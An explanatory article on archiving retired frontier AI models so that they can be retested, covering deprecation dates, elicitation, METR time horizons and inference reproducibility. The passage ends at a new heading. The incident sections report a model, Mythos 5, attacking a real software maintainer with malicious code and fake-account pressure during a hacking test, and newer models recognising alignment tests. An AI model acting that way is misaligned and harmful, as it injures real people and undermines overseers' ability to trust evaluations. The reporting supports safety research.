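# Archiving frontier AI models so that they can be tested again later

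## What does it mean to archive an AI model for later testing?

Archiving an AI model for later testing means keeping a model that its developer once offered to the public, along with whatever is needed to run it, so that people can examine it again years later with better tests. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most of them run only on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so outsiders usually can't test a model once the companies stop serving it, which tends to happen within a year or two.

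Test results, news reports and conversations that users saved remain after a model is retired, but they don't let a researcher ask the model a new question. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the personal website vale.rocks, gives the example of the GPT-3.5 version that ran ChatGPT at its launch in 2022. That version did much to shape the public's idea of AI, but the public can no longer test it.

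### The five parts of a deployed model

The user of a commercial AI service deals with a system of five parts, though people speak of it as one thing, "the model". The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The inference stack is the hardware, software, number formats and settings that the company uses for inference, which means running a trained model to get output. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. The safeguard layer consists of filters, classifiers and monitors outside the model that block or change inputs and outputs. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can act as an agent and work through a task in many steps.

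Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks an assistant why the payroll totals don't add up. The scaffold combines the system prompt, a description of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new question into one long text. A classifier in the safeguard layer screens the question for signs of misuse and lets it through. The inference stack then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. It runs the tokens through the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The stack picks one using a rule fixed by its settings, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, often thousands of times.

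In this case the first tokens are a few lines of code for adding up a column. The weights can produce code but can't execute it, so the scaffold runs the code, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back through the weights. After a few rounds, the output explains in English that someone entered one row twice. A second filter checks the explanation before the user reads it.

Changing any of the parts can change the answer. If the user had asked for something dangerous, the refusal might have come from the weights, because the developer trained the model to decline such requests. It might also have come from a line in the system prompt, or from a classifier that stopped the request before it reached the model. These look much the same to the user, but the difference matters to someone testing the model years later. The tester can learn what the model could do from the weights alone,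 but needs the complete system to learn what a member of the public could have got out of it.

Companies also withdraw the parts on different dates. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed an older moderation model, used to screen text, in October 2025. It set August 26, 2026 as the end date for its Assistants API, a service for building assistants with tools. It scheduled three more products to close on November 30, 2026: one that stored customers' reusable prompts, one for building agents, and the platform on which customers had built their own tests.

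### What a dangerous capability assessment measures

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a protected network. Some assessments also test whether the model itself could cause harm, for instance by getting around the people who supervise it. Testers can't let the real harm happen, so they choose tasks that stand in for it, set the model up to attempt them, and score the attempts.

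Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. They may have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, give it a place to run code, allow it fifty tries and keep the best, or train it a little further on similar problems.

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do the task, at least under those conditions, but a failure could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find a way to draw the ability out. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent try. In a test of ten tries, it has about a 90% chance of failing every time, in which case the testers will probably report that it can't solve the problem. In a test of 500 tries, the same model with the same weights has more than a 99% chance of succeeding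 at least once.

The point can be put more exactly. Let S(m, e) be the score that a snapshot m, meaning one fixed version of a model, reaches on a fixed set of tasks with elicitation method e. Testers at release try some set of methods, E₀, and report the best result:

max S(m, e) over all e in E₀.

Years later, testers have a larger set of methods, E₁, which contains all the old ones and some new ones. Because E₁ includes the old methods, the best score it produces can't be lower than the best score they produced, leaving aside chance variation between runs. The release-day score is therefore a lower bound on what the snapshot can do on those tasks, and later testers may find a higher one. For a danger that nobody had thought of at release, there is no release-day score.

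A later test can also lower an estimate. If the original tasks had leaked into the training data, the model may have scored well from memory, and new tasks of the same difficulty would expose that. Reassessment means testing a stored model again with tests or methods that didn't exist or that nobody used when the model came out. It can correct estimates that were too high or too low, but only if the model still runs.

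### Deprecated and retired

A model is deprecated when its developer has announced its withdrawal but some users can still access it, and retired when the developer no longer offers it to the public. Neither term indicates whether the model's weights still exist.

Companies don't use the words consistently. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses definitions close to those above. A deprecated model still works but has a replacement and a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. An earlier edition, *Model Deprecations*, reserved "deprecated" for models already closed to new customers. OpenAI's guidance for developers now calls the final state "shutdown", but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, written for ordinary users, uses both "deprecated" and "retired" for the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which offers other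 companies' models, uses "legacy" and "end-of-life" instead. Its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that AWS's dates may differ from the model developers' dates.

A model can therefore be withdrawn from one service while it is still available on another. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, but OpenAI plans to keep two snapshots of it running until January 2027 in its API (application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model). Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash in its Gemini API on October 8, 2026, but in mid-November Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it as available to business customers.

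Since October 8, Google has redirected API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who missed the notice and reran an old test under the old name would get a result from Gemini 3.8 Flash, without any error message.

The dates below are for API access. The starting point is the date in the snapshot's name for the Claude and GPT models, and the day of general release for the Gemini models.

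| Model | Starting date | End of access | Time between | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | Google |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | OpenAI |
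| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | almost 20 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o (second snapshot) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | OpenAI |

Anthropic usually deprecates a Claude model about a year after releasing it, according to its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Some models last much longer. OpenAI kept a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 in service until October 2026. Google has recently kept some models in service for less time, and not only its small, cheap ones. It released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026 as its most capable model for complex coding, mathematics and science. A December 1 notice from Google, republished in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, announces that requests for Argon will go to a successor from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's release.

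Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires retiring them sooner. Once the notice period ends, outside testers need the company's special permission to run any test.

### Frozen samples and stored models

An archive would keep the model past that point, much as anti-doping bodies keep athletes' urine and blood samples. They store the samples for up to ten years and test them again when laboratory methods improve. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that retesting 2,727 samples from the 2012 Olympics uncovered 73 violations, mostly through a steroid test that didn't exist in 2012.

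Those samples had passed the tests of their day, just as a frontier model may pass the assessments of its release year. Archiving a model likewise means storing it for a purpose that nobody can yet specify. The hit rate of a little under 3% doesn't carry over to AI, because officials picked the samples partly by how likely doping was in a given sport or country, and nobody knows the corresponding odds for old models. Kuuranne and Saugy (2016), in *Retesting the anti-doping samples*, wrote that laboratories must store samples in a way that leaves them usable for methods not yet developed. Laboratories must also keep the custody documents for as long as they keep the sample, since a positive result is of little use if nobody can show whose urine it was. A retest can use new methods, but it still applies the list of banned substances that was in force on the day of collection.

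Testing uses up a stored urine sample but not a model's weights. A urine sample is a few dozen millilitres, and each analysis consumes some of it. It can also degrade in the freezer, so the officials who chose the London samples had to consider their biological condition. A model's weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy exactly, give to five teams at once and run a million times without changing it.

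A laboratory can test a thawed urine sample with whatever instruments it has bought since the sample was frozen, but someone has to get an archived model running before it can be tested. That requires suitable chips and software, and a faithful test also requires the other parts of the system. Most of the difficulty with a model is in getting it to run again, whereas with urine it is in keeping the sample frozen. Theft could also do more harm, since stolen weights could give the thief every capability the model has, while a stolen urine sample would embarrass one athlete.

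### Storage, access and release

Because of that risk, it helps to keep apart three things that the word "preserve" tends to run together.

Storing a model means keeping it, but a stored model may not be available to use. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) publicly commits the company to preserving model weights for the long term. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and requests to that model now fail.

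Access means someone outside the organization that holds the model can run it, on terms the holder sets. For example, OpenAI tells customers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Such a customer sends requests and gets answers without needing a copy of the weights.

Release means making a model's weights available to download. Meta did this with its Llama models, which anyone with adequate hardware can run. A developer can end access at any time, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

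Testing a model again later requires storing it and giving testers some form of access. The model doesn't have to be released publicly. Public release would make testing easier, because testers could study the model without asking its maker. But if testers discovered a danger in 2030 in a model released in 2026, anyone could already have a copy.

In an early paper on this problem, *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, published in *Nature Communications*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) called on developers and policymakers to find new ways of withdrawing commercial models. They accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but weigh it against the value of preserving a record of the technology and letting scientists continue research across versions. They suggest several arrangements for hosting old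 models. Their case is about history and research in general. Testing old models for dangers is a narrower purpose, and in one respect a less demanding one, because a small number of vetted testers could do it without restoring public access.

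## What could be learned by testing an old model again?

A tester with access to an old model could correct an estimate made when it was released, or look for a capability or hidden behaviour that the first tests missed. The tester could also reconstruct an incident, check a safety claim that the developer made at the time, or measure the old model on the same scale as newer ones. Researchers have already done some of this with models that still ran, but in several cases they had to leave out others because they no longer ran.

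### Old and new models on one scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures what it calls a time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and times their successes, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results:

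P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a)).

Here P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers fitted to that model's results. The horizon is the t at which P(t) = 1/2, which happens when log t = a/b.

The result depends on the tasks as well as the model. In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version that uses 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or let a model collect points without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

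METR had to rerun a model to put it on the new scale, and it reran only 14 of the 33 models that had an old estimate. Seven of the results are below, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
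| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The old and new intervals overlap for every model, so no single change proves that the first estimate was wrong. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which altered the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the frontier horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from a little under fivefold a year to about sevenfold.

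Before OpenAI withdrew o1-preview and a longer-input variant of the March 2023 GPT-4, METR ran both models on the new tasks. METR could probably report the 35% fall in the table only because it tested the GPT-4 variant in time.

METR left out the other 19 models for several reasons, and it doesn't say how many were left out for each. Some were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some models had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. Retirement can't explain every gap, because Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got no new estimate in January, when Anthropic was still serving both. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, so the obstacle there was getting an old model to work with modern tools.

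The missing models weakened the long-run trend most. METR had no new figures for models from before 2023, so it combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This is only weak evidence that the long-run trend is right, because both versions use the same three early estimates. If GPT-3.5 would also have scored lower on the new tasks, as both versions of GPT-4 did, the true trend may be steeper. The comparison since 2023 is more reliable but still imperfect, because the two trends use overlapping but different sets of models.

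Other corrections to this data didn't require the models. METR fixed a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

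In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, looked at the human times instead. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28–47%.

Anyone with the saved results can do this kind of analysis, which is a good reason to save them. But it cannot show how GPT-3.5 would do on a task written in 2026.

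Each time the tasks change, scores on the new set have to be linked to scores on the old one. METR warns that its 228 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. GPT-4 would probably fail nearly all of the new tasks, so running it on them would reveal little. The most useful models for linking two sets are those that pass some tasks in each. GPT-5 may be one of them, but OpenAI will remove it from its API on December 11, 2026.

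### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different reason to run a model again, which was to find out why the model had attacked a stranger. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

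In the worst run, in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had a full record of that run, including the model's written reasoning, which described the people under attack as simulated personas. This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones. But the record couldn't show what the model would have done if it had known they were real.

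Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation by running the model again from points just before the key steps. During long tasks, the scaffold periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they then let the model continue, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses to its commands. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

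After about four edits, most of the model's answers to direct questions described an attack as harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. When the investigators also added a section to the summary that ruled out the attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 samples. A mistake about who was real can't fully explain why it continued. Järviniemi and colleagues think a bias towards finishing the task probably shaped its reasoning, but they call their evidence on the cause indirect because they lacked information about the model's training.

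A first round of tests could also miss a behaviour because a model's answers can differ from its actions. A tester who only put questions to Mythos 5 would have received mostly reassuring answers once the facts were clear. The behaviour emerged only during a long task with obstacles. Testers may think of other such conditions years after a model's release, and they'll need access to the model to try them.

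The replay required more access than an ordinary customer has. AISI could read the full reasoning of every model it analysed, and it ran them all with the filters against hacking switched off. The replay also depended on the incident being discovered while the model could still be run, and incidents don't always come to light that quickly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In the summer of 2026, a search of about 141,000 stored transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. That batch contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. At least six months had passed since then, and some models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, don't stay in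 service that long. To replay such an incident, investigators also need the exact version involved, which an archive of only public releases might not include.

### Checking what a developer claimed

Developers often present a new model as safer than the one before it. An outsider who wants to check this claim with a better test has to be able to run both models.

AISI's second experiment shows why the check may have to wait. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic appeared to have largely fixed the problem within months.

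However, the later models also mentioned far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. For Mythos 5 this happened in only 2% of runs. The investigators can't say how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them its reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated, so it may act differently in a real setting.

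If someone later builds a test that models can't tell apart from ordinary work, running Mythos 5 and its successors on it could show whether the improvement was real. If Mythos 5 were no longer available, the test could still show how the newer models behave, but not how they compare with Mythos 5.

### How quickly researchers lose access

Outside safety testing, researchers already publish many studies that others will soon be unable to repeat. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for original studies from 2022 to March 2026 that applied a specific language model to a biomedical task. A program based on GPT-4o extracted model names from 61,077 abstracts. Two people checked a sample of 50 and found the program about 96% accurate.

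The analysis covers the 50 most common models, which appear 8,931 times in 5,242 papers. A paper that used three models counts three times. In 42% of these mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper was published or was due to retire it within two years. Among mentions of models with a known retirement date, half were of models retired within 538 days of the paper's publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more affected than most, with a third of the 172 papers that used it published after Anthropic had retired it.

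The 42% is probably too low now. Wolfrath and colleagues collected retirement dates in July 2026 and treated GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since scheduled the last GPT-4o snapshots in its API for retirement in January 2027. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of these snapshots to extract the model names, but accessed it through Microsoft's cloud service, which may have different retirement dates.

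Errors in a paper get harder to trace when its model is retired, though its findings don't become false. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes this problem in its own study. Sarkar used a commercial service that hosts open models to measure how consistently language models identify the structure of a prompt, and finished on June 11, 2026. By August 17 the service had dropped ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

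An early version of the study reported that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu couldn't be used for the task. Sarkar later suspected that the problem was the study's own software, which timed out on any answer that took longer than 60 seconds. By then the service no longer offered the models, so Sarkar couldn't confirm or rule this out, and withdrew the finding.

The service ended, but the weights may still be available because the developers of open models publish them. Someone with enough hardware could probably run many of the ten models again. But Sarkar couldn't verify which weights the service had been running under each name, so a new run might not reproduce the old conditions. Much of the study survived because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, and most of the corrections came from reanalysing them. Sarkar recounts that Johnson and Obradovich similarly could no longer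 resubmit the prompts from their own study after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-3.5 model.

Some researchers now collect output from models before the models are withdrawn. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, the linguists Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare human writing with that of 13 models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5. They gave each model the first 500 words of several hundred English and Czech texts and had it write a continuation to compare with the rest of the original. They gave priority to closed models, because anyone can run an open one later, and collected output from GPT-4.5 before OpenAI withdrew it in mid-2025. The original GPT-3 of 2020 was no longer available, and they think it is probably lost for good, so they used a later model with similar characteristics.

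The collection contains about 27 million tokens in English alone. A linguist could use it to check whether GPT-4.5 overused certain words, but it can't show whether GPT-4.5 could find a flaw in a piece of software, because nobody asked the model to do that at the time.

### Test questions that a frozen model can't have seen

Milička and colleagues avoided existing collections of benchmark answers partly because companies often train on the benchmarks to raise their scores.

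Researchers can test an archived model on questions written after its training ended. The stored weights don't change, so a model finished in 2026 can't have memorised the answer to a question first written in 2028. The question does have to be new in substance. If it only rewords a problem from 2020, the model may remember the old solution.

Testers need to know the date of the snapshot, because the date when a model of that name first appeared can be misleading. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, but according to Milička and colleagues, the company later extended the model's training data to June 2024. A question from early June could therefore be in one GPT-4o snapshot's training data but not in another's.

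Comparisons between old and new models need more care. Suppose someone publishes a test in 2027 and gives it to a model from 2026 and a model from 2028. The newer model may have trained on the questions while the older one can't have, so part of any difference between their scores may come from memorization. Fresh, private questions avoid this problem as long as they stay private. When METR runs private tasks on openly released models, it uses only hosting companies that promise not to retain the data. A developer that let outsiders test its archived models would need to make a similar promise, or questions meant for an old model could end up in the training data of its next model.

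Letting the model search the web during the test removes much of this protection. The scaffold adds the search results to the model's input, so a model with weights from 2026 can read pages from 2028. If one of those pages contains the answer, the test measures little more than the model's ability to find and copy it.

Blocking the pages that mention the test helps only partly, because by 2028 the web will also contain methods, software and explanations that didn't exist in 2026. If an old model succeeds with their help, the test doesn't show that it could have succeeded in 2026, with or without web access. Testers can switch off web access, but the results may then understate what users could do with the model when it was in service. A saved collection of web pages from the model's own period would be better, if someone has kept one. Both options keep the model off the live internet, which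 is especially important in hacking tests. AISI routinely gave models internet access before the July incident, but Anthropic notes that AISI no longer does.

### Is a retired model worth the effort?

If a developer has closed all access to a model and kept its weights safe, finding a dangerous ability in it gives nobody a new way to cause harm. Many retired models therefore probably pose no current risk.

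Some retired models can still be used. One cloud service may keep offering a model after another has dropped it, anyone with a copy of an openly released model can keep running it, and a thief could run stolen weights for years. A retired model may also have done harm that nobody connected with it at the time. If a retest showed that a model could have guided a novice towards a biological weapon, investigators would have reason to search old usage logs that they might otherwise never open.

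Good testers are scarce, which is a strong reason to concentrate on newer models. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, then checks for cheating and technical failures. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. In 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that still had no time horizon estimate. A tester who has to choose between one of these models and GPT-4 should usually choose the newer one, and METR skipped some old models that were unlikely to change the trend.

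Still, results from old models can improve judgements about new ones by showing trends that would be missed by testing only the newest model in each series. In AISI's simulated exercises, attempts to deliver malicious code rose from 8% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, and from none with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that rising capability may partly explain the increases, since practical obstacles were the main reason that Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 gave for stopping short.

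Old models could also show how far to trust release-day tests in general. With E₀ for the testers' methods at release and E₁ for the larger set available later, as before, the difference

G(m) = max S(m, e) over E₁ − max S(m, e) over E₀,

is the amount that the first testers missed on the same tasks. If G(m) came out small for twenty archived models, regulators could put more trust in the next release-day assessment. If it were often large, they would want a wide safety margin. The estimate would be rough, because future models may differ from old ones, for instance by recognising tests more often. But nobody can measure G(m) for a model that hasn't yet had its later tests, so the evidence has to come from older models.

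A large G(m) can reflect better elicitation rather than a mistake by the original testers. The later testers may have used a scaffold or a prompting technique that nobody had invented when the model came out.

Testers can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. They would first repeat the original test with the original methods to see whether they get the original score, then try other methods that were available when the model was released, and finally try newer ones. If a method available at release gives a higher score than the one reported, by more than chance would explain, the original testers missed something they could have found. If only newer methods do, the original estimate was reasonable for its time. METR ran a simpler check of this kind, using both its old and its new testing software on some models, and attributed only a small share of the changes in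 its estimates to the switch.

The importance of a score obtained with new methods depends on who could have used those methods on the model. If a company served a model for nine weeks in 2026 and kept the weights secure, the public could never have used a 2029 technique on it, so the new score doesn't measure what the public could have done with the model. If the weights were published or stolen, the technique adds to what people can do with the model now, and the release-day estimate is out of date even though the original testers made no mistake.

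## Why are the weights not enough to bring a model back?

All the tests described so far need a running model, and a file of weights can't run by itself. It needs an inference stack, which has many settings, most of them not stored in the weights file. If someone restores an old model with a badly wrong setting, the output is obviously gibberish. A slightly wrong setting does more harm, because the model still answers sensibly but scores lower than it should, and the tester may report that score as the model's true performance.

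### How weights become text

Running a model also requires its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed table. During training, the model learned a set of values for each number. If a user asked where Richard Feynman was born and the tokenizer used another model's table, "born" might get the number this model had learned for "invoice". The model's answer would also be converted back into text with the wrong table. A smaller mismatch, such as splitting the spaces in computer code differently, could leave a model that chats normally but makes more programming mistakes.

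The chat template then formats the conversation as the developer did in training. It marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and describes the available tools in a set form. Without the right markers, the model may add to the user's question instead of answering it, or keep writing after its answer is complete. Tool use is especially fragile. The programmer Willison (2025) points out in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that developers train models on specific conventions for calling tools, and that slight errors by a host in following them can cause unpredictable failures that are hard to diagnose.

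The surrounding software also determines how much of its earlier reasoning the model sees. In spring 2026, a change meant to save computation dropped earlier reasoning from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) lists this as one of three changes behind complaints that Claude had got worse. The other two were a new default for how much the model reasons and a system prompt change meant to make the model less wordy. None of the three affected the API.

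Bringing a model back also requires the right number format. Developers often keep weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Many hosts round them to 8 or 4 bits (quantization) to save memory and time. Four bits can represent only 16 values, though software extends their range by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

Compression can do a lot of damage or almost none. Willison reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems when run by the best hosts, but 36.7% when run by a company that sells heavily compressed models. But all three hosts that served the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights in autumn 2026 matched the 8-bit original, according to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company.

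The chip then runs small programs called kernels, which multiply and add the numbers, layer by layer, until every token in the table has a score. A faulty kernel can change these scores, and even correct kernels give slightly different scores on different chips.

Finally, the sampling settings turn the scores into a choice. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

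where T is the temperature. Take three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leading candidate rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software keeps only the most likely candidates, taking as few as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the first two candidates have a combined probability of 91%, so the third can never appear.

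People get sampling settings wrong even when the developer is around to ask. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, investigated odd test scores that users had reported for one of its models. A significant share came from misused sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

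Two more settings control output length. An output limit cuts the model off after a certain number of tokens, and reasoning effort sets how much the model reasons before it answers. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, GLM-5.3 got 7.6% of 250 hard academic questions right on a host that cut it off at 16,384 tokens, 24.8% on a host that allowed 32,000, and 63.6% on Artificial Analysis's own servers.

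Microsoft's cloud service had a milder problem in August 2025. It was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the reasoning effort setting and processed every request at medium effort. Willison reports that gpt-oss-120b's score there on the mathematics problems rose from 80% to 93.3% after Microsoft fixed the fault.

A tester who restored GLM-5.3 in 2031 with the right weights but the 16,384-token limit would conclude that the model could answer almost none of these questions, when it could answer well over half. If the questions were about making a pathogen, the low score would look like evidence that the model was safe.

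### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same text

Because of rounding, the same weights and the same question usually don't produce the same answer every time, even at temperature 0.

A simplified computer that keeps only three significant digits would get different results for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Going from left to right, it gets 1004 and rounds it to 1000. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the result is 1000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 16, and 1000 + 16 is 1016, which it rounds to 1020.

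Suppose this sum is the score of the token "Queens", and the token "New" has a score of 1010. "New" has the higher score with the first order of addition, and "Queens" does with the second. The model then continues from a different text in each case, so the two answers can become very different. Real chips work in binary and usually carry more digits in their sums, so the errors are much smaller, but the gap between the top two tokens is often tiny as well.

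The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. When a batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums on its own. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add up the partial results.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason why commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When the lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), the result was the same to the last digit every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because cores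 finish in an unpredictable order.

The lab then sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

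Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem by adding up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. Matrix multiplication, normalization and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, all need such kernels. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces depends on how busy the chip is. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a last piece, so the order never changes. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

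The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. An archive that tests a model a few times a year could probably accept the remaining 60% increase in running time, though a company with millions of customers would notice it.

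Batch-invariant kernels can't reproduce answers that a model gave without them, because those answers depended on batches that nobody recorded. The kernels also guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or version of PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, may change the result.

Rounding can change test scores as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of several models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16, but hardly varied with 32-bit numbers. The contest has only 30 questions, so 9% is about three questions, which is still a large swing for the same weights and questions. Reasoning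 models varied more than others, and their top two candidates for the next token were often nearly tied.

### What happens when other companies run published weights

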